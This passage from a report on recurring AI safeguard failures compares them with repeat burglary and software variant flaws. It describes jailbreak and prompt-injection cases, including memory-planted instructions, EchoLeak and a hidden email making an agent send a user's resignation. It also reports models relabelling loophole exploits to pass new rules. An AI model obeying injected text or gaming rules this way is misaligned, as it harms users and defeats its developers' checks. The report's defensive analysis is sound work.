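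| Months between the failure and the month in question | Risk if the behavior has not failed in between | Risk regardless of what happened in between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 17.2% | 19.5% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 19.5% |
| 6 | 7.1% | 19.5% |
| 12 | 2.8% | 19.5% |

The right-hand column stays flat because the weak behaviors remain weak. If attackers' learning had caused the pattern, the figure would drop toward the average as their knowledge went out of date. The middle column times only the next failure, so someone who plotted it might wrongly conclude that attackers return while their knowledge is fresh and then lose interest. A developer should therefore follow each failed behavior for a fixed period and count all its later failures.

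This check is limited because an effective patch would also bring the right-hand column down, as would a new model version that happened to strengthen the weak behaviors. A falling line therefore has several possible explanations, though a flat one is still good evidence for a lasting weakness.

The ratio in the example also depends heavily on the time window. Counted by month, a behavior that failed in one period is 4.1 times as likely as the average behavior to fail in the next. Counted by half-year it is 2.5 times as likely, and by year 1.6 times, because nearly every weak behavior fails at least once over a long enough period, which limits how high the ratio can go. The fourfold figure from Kirkholt covers a year, so it indicates a much stronger concentration than a fourfold figure from a monthly failure log would.

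A developer who can't tell the two accounts apart can still use the count to decide where to look first. The 48 behaviors that fail in a typical month are less than 5 percent of the total, but they include 30 of the 100 weak ones.

### Fixed and changing risk in burglary data

Unequal risk may not explain the whole pattern in real burglaries. Johnson (2008), in *Repeat Burglary Victimisation*, simulated households whose risk depended on several lasting factors, and varied how much a burglary raised the risk afterward. Reinhart and Greenhouse (2018), in *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates*, report that the simulations matched recorded burglaries much better when a burglary raised later risk than when it did not. They add that different simulations by Short and colleagues in 2009 gave a similar result for Los Angeles.

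Most studies of near repeats use the Knox test, which epidemiologists developed to detect contagion. Researchers count the pairs of burglaries that are close in both place and time, for example within 200 meters and one week. They then shuffle the dates among the locations many times and count the close pairs in each shuffled version. Shuffling preserves the dangerous streets and the busy months but breaks any link between particular places and times. Many researchers have taken a Knox ratio (the real count divided by the shuffled count) clearly above one as evidence of a boost.

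In *The Burglary Boost*, Ornstein and Hammond (2016) accept that lasting differences between places do not produce a false sign of learning in the Knox test. They cite Johnson's simulation and a later one by Pitcher and Johnson (2011), which also modeled individual targets. Given these simulations, the objection raised by the two-group example does not apply to the Knox test.

But risk doesn't always stay fixed. Ornstein and Hammond simulated a city of 10,000 blocks in which a burglary had no effect on later ones. Every 30 days a randomly chosen area became more dangerous, and the larger the increase, the more often the Knox test wrongly detected a boost. With a thirtyfold increase, the ratio for burglaries within one day and two blocks of each other was 4.7. The danger covered an area of 20 by 20 blocks for a month, but a police chief might have concluded from the ratio that it was greatest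 next door on the following day. That ratio was also based on only 11 pairs among 347 simulated burglaries.

The same researchers examined 52,757 burglaries in Washington, DC, from 2000 to mid-2012. The risk fell northwest of the Anacostia River and stayed level or rose slightly southeast of it. When they analyzed the data one month at a time, the Knox ratio averaged about 1.1, and only a third of the ratios were statistically significant. When they analyzed it one year at a time, the ratio averaged 1.4, and all were significant. Smaller samples would explain the loss of significance but not the lower average, because the length of the window didn't change the average in simulations with constant risk. Part of the apparent boost in Washington therefore came from neighborhoods whose risk was changing. Ornstein and Hammond still think burglaries are partly contagious, because studies of repeat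 offenders also suggest this.

Relative risk probably changes faster in AI products than in city neighborhoods. A new model version can weaken one behavior for the six weeks until the next release, and the failures in those weeks will cluster even if every attacker works alone. Analysts can fairly easily adapt the remedy for burglary data, which is to analyze short periods, by making sure that no period spans two model versions. This reduces the sample size, which is less of a problem for a developer with a log of every attempt than for a police force.

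### Estimating both parts at once

Reinhart and Greenhouse use what statisticians call a self-exciting model, in which each event can raise the rate of later events for a while. Seismologists use models of this type for earthquakes and their aftershocks. For a single safeguarded behavior, the rate of failures at time *t* would be

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ (θ/τ) · e^(−(*t* − *tᵢ*)/τ)

where the sum runs over all past failures, at times *tᵢ*. The background rate μ represents the lasting weakness. Each past failure adds a contribution that decays over time, with τ setting how slowly, and θ is the average number of further failures that one failure directly triggers.

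Suppose the background rate μ is 0.1 failures a week, θ is 0.5 and τ is two weeks. Just after an isolated failure, the rate jumps to 0.35 a week, and two weeks later it has dropped to 0.19. Triggered failures can trigger others, so the long-run average is 0.1/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2 a week. Half of all failures come from learning and would stop if attackers could no longer learn from one another. If the developer removed the weakness, μ would be zero and the triggered failures would soon stop too.

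In Reinhart and Greenhouse's model of burglary, the background rate depends on features of each city block, and each crime's contribution to the rate shrinks with distance as well as time. They show that leaving out either the local risk factors or the near repeats distorts the estimate of the other. In one set of simulations, they estimated the effects of two local risk factors while ignoring near repeats, and both estimates shrank toward zero as near repeats became more common. In another, a factor with no effect appeared to attract crime because it described a ring around a dangerous square, and near repeats spilled into the ring. An AI developer could similarly blame a harmless product feature for failures that attackers had carried over from a neighboring feature.

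They also did the reverse and left out a real risk factor. On average, this put the estimate of θ 0.18 above its true value and made the boost seem to last 70 percent longer than it did. The model had treated crimes that clustered for a lasting reason as crimes that had triggered one another. In the two-group example, a model that assigned the same background rate to all 1,000 behaviors would make the same mistake and find a boost where none existed.

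Real data from Pittsburgh fit what the simulations suggested. Using 2,892 burglaries from one year, with population density as the only risk factor, Reinhart and Greenhouse estimated that each burglary triggered 0.76 others. Adding home ownership and other features of the blocks lowered the estimate to 0.59, with the effect decaying over about 47 days and 470 feet. The estimate fell to 0.45 when they also let car thefts and other thefts trigger burglaries, though part of that drop only reassigns the triggering from burglaries to other crimes. Their diagnostic plots suggested that the models still missed some lasting differences between places, so even these estimates may be too high. The estimates also cover only near repeats, because the model excludes triggering at exactly the same location.

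The opposite error occurs when researchers can't see everything that an event triggers. In simulations with a true θ of 0.5, the estimate fell to 0.34 because some of the triggered crimes happened outside the study area. Correcting for this raised it to 0.47. AI developers have the same problem if they log only their own products, because a company's data won't show that a jailbreak that worked on its model has spread to a competitor's.

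Without an agreed measure of distance between attacks, a developer could estimate the boost only within a single behavior or within families of attacks defined in advance. Either way, the estimate of θ would depend on how well the developer had described the lasting differences between behaviors, so a range of estimates under different descriptions would show the uncertainty better than a single number.

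### Repeat victims of computer crime

Surveys of businesses show that fraud is strongly concentrated on certain victims. SC Magazine UK reports that 3 percent of British businesses had suffered a fraud resulting from a cyber breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Of those, 63 percent said it had happened once, and the average was two frauds per victim. If every business faced the same risk, only about 1.5 percent of victims would suffer a second fraud within the year. In the survey, up to 37 percent did, about 25 times as many. Part of the excess may come from counting, since a business that pays three false invoices from the same criminal could report one fraud or three.

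The figures do not show whether the criminals had learned anything. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, the 2026 study of British businesses, uses data from the 2024 Cyber Security Breaches Survey. It distinguishes repeat victimization from multiple victimization, in which a business suffers different kinds of crime. It analyzes both with a framework that includes a target's value and how visible and accessible it is to offenders. These are mostly lasting traits, so the framework is better suited to testing the flag account. To test for learning, researchers would also need to know when each attack happened and who carried it out.

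Criminals who steal passwords with fake bank pages often put those pages on other people's websites, after breaking in through outdated software. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton studied how these criminals find the sites, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evil Searching* summarizes the results. Moore and Clayton counted a site as compromised again only if a new fake page appeared at least a week after the previous one, to avoid counting one criminal's continuing work as a repeat. In 83 percent of these repeat cases, the new page was in a different directory, which suggests that a different attacker had broken in by a different route.

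In *What we now know about phishing websites*, Clayton (2009) reports that 9 percent of sites were compromised again within 4 weeks and 19 percent within 24 weeks. If all sites had faced the same constant risk, 9 percent in 4 weeks would have grown to about 43 percent in 24. As in the two-group example, the lower figure could mean that the risk faded after each break-in, or that a minority of very weak sites were compromised again quickly and the remaining sites were stronger.

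Unlike burglary researchers, Moore and Clayton could also see the search terms that had brought visitors to some of the sites, because 2,486 sites had left their visitor statistics open to the public. On 204 of these, they found searches that only an attacker was likely to make. Of those 204 sites, 48 percent were compromised again within 24 weeks, compared with 29 percent of the other sites with open statistics. In 25 cases they could compare the date of a search with the date of a second break-in, and in 20 of them the two happened on the same day.

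Clayton concluded that independent attackers were finding the same sites through search engines, and that owners were removing the fake pages without fixing the underlying problem. That is mainly a flag explanation, and the search terms support it up to a point. On 126 sites, attackers had searched for software with a known vulnerability, which was there before anyone broke in. But on 56 sites they had searched for signs of an existing fake page, and on 47 for control programs that an earlier intruder might have left behind. Those searches depend on the first break-in, so they fit the boost account even though the second attacker may never have met or heard of the first. (Some sites attracted more than one type of search.)

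An earlier attack can also leave traces in an AI product, such as the instructions that the ZombieAgent researchers planted in ChatGPT's memory. If a developer blocked the original email but left those instructions in place, the harm would return without any new attack. That developer would be much like a website owner who deletes a fake bank page but leaves the intruder's control program running.

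### Evidence that would separate the accounts for models

For AI models, the most direct way to tell a lasting weakness from attackers' learning would be to compare attackers who have seen the first attack with attackers who know nothing about it. A developer could recruit testers of similar skill, divide them at random into two groups, and give both the same patched system and the same number of attempts. Only one group would see the original attack. If both groups got through about equally often, the weakness would be easy to find without help, and keeping the first attack secret would achieve little. If the informed group did much better, knowing about the attack would be an important part of the risk. Automated attackers would keep the cost of this experiment low, but the developer would have to use an attack that had never been public, since public attacks may already be in the attacking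 models' training data.

Duplicate reports already provide some of this evidence. OpenAI had found the problem behind the leak from ChatGPT's code environment before Check Point reported it, which suggests that people could find the flaw without hearing of it from others. A service that receives flaw reports for many companies could calculate how often two people report the same flaw before either report is public. The rate would be hard to interpret if most reporters used the same tools or read the same research, because they might have learned from a common source.

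If attackers are learning, published attacks should also return sooner than attacks the developer has withheld. But simply comparing the two would be misleading, because publication often follows a repair and may also cause one. Moore and Clayton found that sites on PhishTank, a public list of fake pages, were slightly less likely to be compromised again than unlisted sites. The list apparently did more to help owners and hosting companies clean up sites than to help criminals find targets.

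A developer could avoid this problem by choosing at random which attacks to publish first. Out of 40 patched attacks of similar severity, it could publish 20 immediately and the other 20 after three months, and compare how often each set returned during those three months. Attackers can also learn from the patch itself, so the developer would have to release the patches for both sets in the same way. It would also need to count returns from its own logs rather than from outside reports, because publication attracts researchers, who would report more bypasses of the published attacks even if criminals were using both sets equally. This experiment would be hard to justify for open-weight models, where people may still be running copies without the patch.

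It also helps to know whether the same offender comes back. *Them Again?* (Bernasco, 2008) examined solved burglaries in and around The Hague. When two burglaries occurred at the same address within a week, the same offender was involved in 98 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent when they were more than three months apart. For different addresses within 100 meters of each other, the share fell from 89 percent within a week to 3 percent after three months.

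These percentages are probably too high. Police had solved only 3,624 of the 58,395 recorded burglaries, and because an officer who catches a burglar will ask about other break-ins nearby, two burglaries by one person are more likely to both be solved than two by different people. Bernasco puts more weight on the steady decline with time and distance than on the percentages, though even the decline may partly reflect where detectives looked. *A Networked Boost*, which traced the links between burglars who worked together, found support for explanations based on attractive targets, connected offenders and the same offender returning, with the strongest support for the last.

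Bernasco also describes how different burglars could hit the same house within days, because the family is away on vacation or nobody has replaced the broken window. Neither reason involves learning, and both raise the risk only briefly. Tips seem to matter less than some interviews suggest. In one study Bernasco cites, only 18 of 80 burglars had ever used secondhand information to burgle a house that someone else had already burgled. A floor plan is hard to convey in conversation, but a jailbreak prompt can be copied exactly, so a low rate of returning attackers would not count against the boost account for models as it would for burglary.

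An attacker who runs a thousand prompts a day against every behavior will return to the ones they broke, so their return is weak evidence of learning. A better test compares an attacker's later attempts on behaviors they broke with their attempts on equally weak behaviors they had not broken. The Tensor Trust figures on reuse come close to this, but those players were copying attacks that had beaten them, and the figures don't show how many later break-ins would have happened anyway.

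Developers of hosted models can track accounts, payment details and network addresses, but attackers can change all three, so matching by account will miss some who return. Matching by the wording of prompts can mistake different people for one returning attacker, because thousands of strangers may paste the same text from a website. A developer who used both methods could at least set a lower limit (from accounts) and an upper limit (from wording) on how much of the recurrence comes from the same people.

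### Incident variants and public databases

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, has a category for recurring failures. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes an "incident variant" as an event with similar causes, harms and system characteristics to an incident already in the database. This differs from a variant of an attack. If one exploit produces malware in January and phishing emails in March, both attacks use the same weakness, but the harms may be too different for the second event to count as an incident variant. Two companies' products could also fail in similar ways for similar reasons without anyone reusing an attack.

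Russo and colleagues used a version of the database with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, or about 4.7 reports per incident. Many reports usually mean that many journalists covered one event. For example, two news stories about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse count as one incident. The terms are easy to mix up. Russo and colleagues call the 475 items in their test set variants, but that number matches the eighth of the reports they had set aside for testing.

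Editors decide by hand which incident a new report belongs to, and the researchers warn that these decisions may be inconsistent. They propose software that ranks existing incidents by how similar their text is to the new report. This should help editors group stories about the same event. It would be less reliable for finding repeats of a weakness, since news stories describe what happened to people, and a single weakness can lead to very different stories.

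There is no agreement on how to count repeats. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread across many deployments. If a jailbreak worked on 50 customers' chatbots in one weekend, a database might record one incident, with no repeats, or 50 incidents, 49 of them repeats.

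Even with a settled rule, the databases lack the information to separate a lasting weakness from attackers' learning. The AI Incident Database records the organizations involved, the system's purpose, who was affected and the kind of harm. To fit a self-exciting model, researchers would also need the date of each failure, the number of failed attempts, the dates of patches and some indication of who was attacking. The databases are also biased toward patches that failed, as the public record is.

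Developers hold much of this information, but their records have gaps too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. If users are more likely to report a failure they have recently read about, publicity will raise the number of recorded repeats even if the attacks haven't changed. A developer can check for this by running the same automated search over logs from before and after the publicity.

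Mandatory reporting is unlikely to fill the gap soon. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53 also requires severe harm, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Most jailbreaks that return after a patch would meet neither definition, so developers would not have to report the original failure or its return on that basis.

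## Finding the cause a patch has to remove

A developer can learn from a count of repeats that a weakness is still there, but to identify it, someone has to work back from the attack to the property of the system that allowed it. The best public record of what happens when this work stops too early comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in widely used software. Since 2019, the team has tracked zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and compared them with previously reported flaws.

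### Old flaws in new attacks

Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* counted 24 zero-days detected that year, 6 of them closely related to flaws already disclosed. Some attackers needed to change only a line or two of code. In one case, a Windows helper program for printing copied memory to any address a message specified. Attackers had already exploited this flaw through one type of message, and in 2020 they exploited it through another.

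Internet Explorer's old scripting engine sometimes failed to track a variable that a script was still using, so the script kept reading memory that an attacker could fill. Between December 2018 and January 2020, one group exploited four flaws of this type, using the same method each time. Microsoft's September 2019 patch did not stop the attack that had prompted it, and the company released another in November.

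Stone calls a patch correct if it ends all exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if it covers every place where the flaw occurs. A complete patch has to be both. Microsoft's September patch was not correct, and the earlier Windows fix was not comprehensive because it left another type of message open to attack.

By June 15, 2022, Project Zero knew of 18 zero-days from that year, and at least 9 were variants of flaws that vendors had patched. Stone (2022) describes two ways the earlier fixes had failed. Some had blocked the route the demonstration attack took but left the flaw reachable by another route. Others had worked until a later software change undid them. Project Zero calls the resulting flaws variants in both cases, but this report calls the second kind regressions.

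Stone (2022) traced one of the regressions, in Apple's Safari browser, through nine years of code changes. Safari could discard a web page's saved state while one of the browser's functions was still using it. In 2013, developers fixed this by making the functions keep the state until they had finished, including functions the original report had not mentioned. In December 2016, during a reorganization that touched 95 files, a developer removed that protection from one function, apparently because nearby code made it look unnecessary. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by January 2022, when Apple fixed it again.

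The developers who repaired the flaw in 2013 also wrote a test, but it checked only the route in the original report. When Stone ran the test on the vulnerable version, it passed because other protections still blocked that route. It would probably have passed at any time in those five years. Stone doesn't blame the mistake on carelessness, because two large changes in late 2016 each altered more than 2,000 lines, too many for reviewers to check in detail, and companies seldom reward detailed review.

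Google (2023) reports that 17 of the 41 zero-days in all of 2022 were variants, and that 8 of the 17 were variants of zero-days from 2020 or 2021. The rise from a quarter in 2020 to about two-fifths could mean that vendors were fixing flaws less thoroughly, that attackers were using variants more often, or that defenders had become better at detecting variants or at recognizing them as variants. Google thinks the explanation is probably a mixture of these. With numbers this small, the rise could also be due to chance.

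More recent figures are harder to compare. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 but doesn't give the share that were variants. *X.js* covers 2026, but it counts repeated classes of weakness rather than repeated flaws. Those repeats made up 1 to 10 percent of each year's advisories through 2024, 14 percent in 2025 and 45 percent in 2026. Without openclaw, the 2026 share is still 34 percent.

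In AI agents and tools, a group that openclaw dominates, the repeat came a median of 11 days after the previous advisory, compared with 2.8 years in other libraries. The short gap could mean that people return to a flaw while it is fresh, but heavy scrutiny of a popular new product would also produce it. Large audits with AI tools may explain why old libraries suddenly had new advisories. For 94 advisories in the benchmark, the demonstration attack still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of these are probably clerical errors, but in two packages with at least half a million weekly downloads each, the attack still worked on the newest release.

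The zero-day failure rates of a quarter or half don't apply to patches in general. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined 25,113 open-source software flaws with published patches. The first fix was incomplete in 641 cases, or 2.6 percent, and introduced a new bug in 119. Project Zero started from flaws that attackers had exploited, and attackers have good reason to choose the ones that are easiest to find. The 2.6 percent figure is probably too low, because a variant that gets its own entry in the database doesn't count as a second patch for the original flaw.

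Many incomplete fixes are only slightly wrong. One in the Linux kernel rejected numbers above a maximum but let negative ones through, and the correction took 18 days. An iPhone fix in Stone's 2022 list had almost the same defect. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports that most incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel changed little code, and that the follow-up fixes tended to be even smaller. A fix can be one line short of complete with nothing to alert the developer. Qi and colleagues used seven programs that detect vulnerable code to check whether flaws had survived their fixes, and none classified even half of the samples correctly. They left out large language models because the answers might have been in the training data.

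### Proposed causes in language models

Stone could identify the line of code that brought the Safari flaw back, but nobody can do that for a jailbreak, because a model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted together during training. Researchers have instead proposed that the causes lie in how developers train and design models, and each proposed cause implies that certain kinds of patch will fail.

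Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023) that a model's training goals can conflict. Developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can exploit the conflict, for example by adding a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer that the model can't follow while refusing. The persona prompts of 2022 and 2023 similarly asked the model to play a character who never refuses. If conflicting goals are the cause, teaching the model to refuse one such prompt will leave many others that still work, and training it to refuse more in general will make it refuse some harmless requests too.

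The same paper also proposed that safety training covers only part of what a model can do. A model learns from a wide range of text, including rare languages and encodings, while the examples that teach it to refuse are mostly ordinary requests in ordinary words. It may therefore understand an encoded request without recognizing that it should refuse. On this account, a patch for one encoding won't protect against others, and each new ability can create another gap. A filter less capable than the model will also miss things the model understands, as happened when Grok decrypted a page that filters could not read.

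The gap seems to involve framing as well as format. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked models outright for weaknesses in sets of rules, and the models often refused. They almost never refused when asked to earn the highest score under the same rules, although that task also led them to find loopholes. They also refused far more often when the rules described realistic institutions than when a matched set described invented worlds. Refusal apparently depended more on how harmful a request sounded than on what the answer could do. Teaching a model to recognize more requests that sound harmful would do little to change that dependence.

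Another proposal is that the weakness lies in the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changed how replies begin. A model that starts by refusing usually keeps refusing, but once it starts to comply, it tends to continue. More training on opening refusals would then fail against any attack that gets the model past its opening. Training the model to stop partway through a harmful answer should work better, and it did in the paper's experiments. This proposal is the most hopeful because one repair could stop many differently worded attacks. But the evidence comes from models that answered immediately, and current models often reason at length first, so the opening of the reply may matter less.

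A single attack can fit several of these explanations. A developer could try to separate them by changing one thing at a time:

- Remove the instruction that conflicts with refusing. If the model now refuses, conflicting aims are probably part of the cause.
- Put the same request in plain language. If the model refuses that version, its safety training probably didn't cover the original form.
- Start the reply with a refusal and let the model continue. If the rest is safe, the weakness is probably in the opening.

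These comparisons are an inference from the proposals rather than an established test, and each needs many attempts because a model's answers vary.

Prompt injection has a more basic proposed cause. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares it with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it takes in the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next.

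If that is the cause, a list of forbidden phrases will fail because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Marking outside text as data, or training the model to give it less authority, should make attacks rarer but won't rule them out. Limits on what an agent can do after it reads hostile text are the most likely to hold, but they have to cover more than the rule on web addresses that ZombieAgent got around.

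### Patches aimed at what the attack looked like

Liu and colleagues also studied patches that follow the wording of an exploit. They built 72 simulated settings governed by written rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that later amendments closed. They removed the amendments and trained a model to score as highly as possible under the original rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, the system added a written rule against it, and strategies that broke the new rule earned nothing. The model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes the real amendments had closed.

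In five settings, the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. In the settings about drug patents and credit cards, later strategies kept the original exploit and changed its description to fit the new rules. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the rules, many of which banned the visible form of a strategy but not its mechanism. Even penalties 20 times the original level mainly delayed the first loophole, and the model still found most of the historical ones.

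The study is limited by its simplified settings, its use of open-weight models that were not the most capable available, and its reliance on another language model to judge whether two loopholes were the same (the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 pairs). Its patches were also written rules that a model tried to work around, whereas a jailbreak patch changes the model under attack or adds safeguards around it. Even so, a developer who writes a filter from one reported prompt has a similar problem to someone who writes a rule from one reported loophole, because both have to guess which part of a single example matters.

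The fixes to n8n followed the same pattern in ordinary software, although its developers responded quickly. *Weird Machine Compositors* says they released the first fix within 48 hours, during the December holidays, and the researchers got past it the next day. In January the developers shipped nine more fixes. In February a single piece of code got past all nine, because they ran at a later stage than the one where the code escaped. The check at that earlier stage handled 25 of the 72 kinds of element in the programming language and let the others through.

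*Weird Machine Compositors* calls this approach unfixable because the language keeps growing and a list of forbidden elements will always lag behind. It recommends listing the few things code may do and blocking everything else. The researchers work for Pillar Security, a vendor with an interest in alarming conclusions, but other teams broke the same protection in unrelated ways within a few months. Oracle had also given up on a comparable protection for Java after years of escapes and patches. So for n8n there was a plausible root cause and a known way to remove it, though the fix would allow users to do less.

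### When no complete fix is known

Developers can list the elements of a programming language they will allow because its grammar is finite, but they can't list every safe English sentence. If a model also can't reliably tell an instruction from a quotation, nobody knows how to build a complete fix. Developers who keep patching anyway, rather than leaving users exposed while they wait for one, can make attacks rarer, harder to carry out and less damaging, as banks do with fraud and locks do with burglary. On this view, a returning failure doesn't mean the previous patch was a mistake.

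OpenAI takes roughly this position about Atlas, its web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and says it will probably never be fully "solved". In response, the company tries to find attacks before criminals do. It trained a model to attack the agent, and let that model test each attack in a simulator and see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

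The attacking model found strategies that human testers had missed, some of which led the agent through dozens of steps or more. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a hidden instruction in an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained the agent against the new attacks and gave the updated version to all Atlas users. It published no before-and-after success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped.

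David C of the NCSC also doubts that a cure will come. This agreement matters because the NCSC doesn't sell a browser, while a company benefits if customers accept that a flaw is permanent. But David C puts more weight on using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do, and advises against using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode partly follows this approach of restricting the system. Anthropic expects further jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, which amounts to a similar admission that some risk will remain.

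How much a lower success rate helps depends on the attacker. Suppose a patch cuts the chance that a malicious email works from 10 percent to 1 percent. A criminal who sends one email to each of 100,000 users will succeed about 1,000 times instead of 10,000. But a criminal who sends 500 different emails to one executive still has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent. Lowering the success rate is therefore a reasonable aim against mass attacks, but it does little to protect a targeted individual unless the developer also limits the number of attempts or the damage each can do.

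Critics are right that the Internet Explorer patches treated symptoms, since a more thorough fix was possible and the same group kept coming back. But it would be wrong to fault OpenAI for not having already built a model that never mistakes data for instructions. The root cause may lie outside the model. An agent that reads strangers' emails can leak private data only if it can access the data and has some way to send it out. Taking away either would end that kind of leak, even if the model remained just as easy to fool.

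Closing an agent's outgoing channel makes it less useful, and many customers may prefer the risk. In that case, "no complete fix exists" means that no fix keeps all the features, and the company should say so. The claim is easier to defend for jailbreaks where the answer itself is harmful. The user is the attacker, so there is no outgoing channel to close, and a developer can't remove the model's ability to answer questions without removing the product.

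### From the reported attack to the cause

Aviation accident investigators usually look beyond the pilot's last mistake to what led to it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt this approach to AI agents. They trace a failure to an error in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, and trace that error to factors in the system and the context. The system includes the agent's training, standing instructions and surrounding code. The context is the task, the tools and the information the agent had. Words such as "noticed" and "understood" describe behavior here and don't imply that the agent has a humanlike mind.

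EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why investigators need internal records. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the surrounding code had neither caught the instructions nor blocked the leak. They could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Clearer marking of outside text might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second. Logs of the model's reasoning could help investigators determine which happened, although the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match what produced its answer.

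Developers may delete those records before anyone needs them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and the ZombieAgent report came more than three months after the ShadowLeak report. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for longer when an incident needs investigation, along with a record of every change to the model and the code around it. The record of changes matters because several changes may combine to cause a failure. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately.

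The questions below combine this framework, Stone's advice on analyzing flaws, and the organizational problems that Qi and colleagues found behind repeated patches. No one appears to have tested this combination on AI failures.

1. What happened between the attacker's text and the harm? List the steps from the logs, including every tool the agent used and every filter that examined the text.
2. Has anyone fixed this before? For a regression, look for the change that undid the fix. Otherwise, look for what the fix missed.
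3. Which steps could an attacker replace? Change one step at a time and repeat the attack. A step that attackers can swap for another is only a route, while a step that every successful version needs may be the root cause.
4. What in the model contributed? Use the comparisons above to look for conflicting aims, gaps in safety training and weak openings. For an injection, check whether the model treats the same instruction differently when it comes from a stranger.
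5. What in the product turned a bad output into harm? The agent may have had more access than its task required, or two features may be safe separately and dangerous together, as when n8n evaluated the same input twice.
6. What in the organization let the failure through? Possibilities include a rushed fix, a change too large to review, or an earlier report that nobody followed up. Seniority is no safeguard. Highly experienced developers wrote nearly all the first patches that introduced new vulnerabilities in the open-source study.
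7. Where else does the same weakness exist? Check sibling models, neighboring features and older versions still in use.
8. What should change if the explanation is right? Before writing the patch, describe a differently worded attack that it should stop. If that attack still works afterward, the investigation has found a route and has to go back to the third question.

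## Protecting recent victims and their neighbors: what burglary trials found

Since the 1980s, burglary researchers have tested protecting recently burgled homes first, and often their neighbors as well. Burglary fell by three-quarters on the Kirkholt estate, where the best-known early scheme ran. Later randomized trials of cheaper schemes found small effects or none.

### The Kirkholt project

Kirkholt was an estate of 2,280 council-owned homes. In early 1985, burglaries there were running at about 25 a year for every 100 homes, more than double the rate in areas a national survey classed as high-risk. Before choosing any measures, Forrester and colleagues arranged interviews with 76 convicted burglars from the surrounding district, 237 Kirkholt victims and 136 of the victims' neighbors. The neighbors lived in nearly identical houses, so differences between them and the victims might show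 what burglars looked for. Window locks made no difference. But 80 percent of neighbors said their own homes had looked occupied at the time of the burglary, compared with 42 percent of victims, and neighbors were almost twice as likely to keep a dog.

The interviews also showed how burglars got in and what they took. In 22 percent of burglaries they pushed on a door until it gave way, so a better lock in the same frame would have helped little. Neighbors could see 70 percent of the entry points. Many homes had coin-operated gas and electricity meters. Burglars took cash from the meters in 49 percent of cases, and in 27 percent they took nothing else.

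The team decided to concentrate on recent victims, mainly because of their fourfold risk of a second burglary. The choice was also practical, because new victims came at a fairly steady rate that a small staff could keep up with, and few people would object to helping victims first. Choosing one street, or one group such as single parents, might have caused resentment.

From November 1986, a police officer offered each new victim a security survey within days, and a council carpenter fitted the recommended hardware. The housing department had set aside £75,000 for this over three years. The full package began in March 1987. Fuel companies replaced coin meters, and project workers marked valuables with postcodes. The workers also asked the six or so nearest households to watch the burgled home, an arrangement the team called a "cocoon". Eighty-five percent of the neighbors they approached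 agreed, and these households could have their own security improved too.

The first report put the number of burglaries from January to September at 316 in 1986 and 147 in 1987. Monthly figures in *The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project* (Forrester, Frenz and colleagues, 1990) show that these totals cover only March to September. Adding January and February gives 426 and 271. Burglaries therefore fell by 53 percent over the months when the full package was running, but by only 36 percent from January to September.

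Burglaries in Kirkholt kept falling, from 526 in the year before the full package to 223, 167 and 132 in the three years after it. The earlier total was not unusually high, so the fall was more than a return to normal after a bad year. Burglary in the rest of the police sub-division also dropped, by 24 percent between 1986 and 1989. If Kirkholt had followed the same trend, it would have had about 389 burglaries in 1989, but it had 145, which is 63 percent fewer.

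### Which part of the package worked

When a package of four measures works, any one of them or any combination might be responsible, which gives 15 possible explanations. Forrester and colleagues accepted this in advance. They thought a package was more likely to reduce burglary than a single measure, and they cared more about reducing it than about explaining how. In the second phase, the project added a credit union, lessons in schools and group work for offenders on probation, so the later falls have even more possible explanations.

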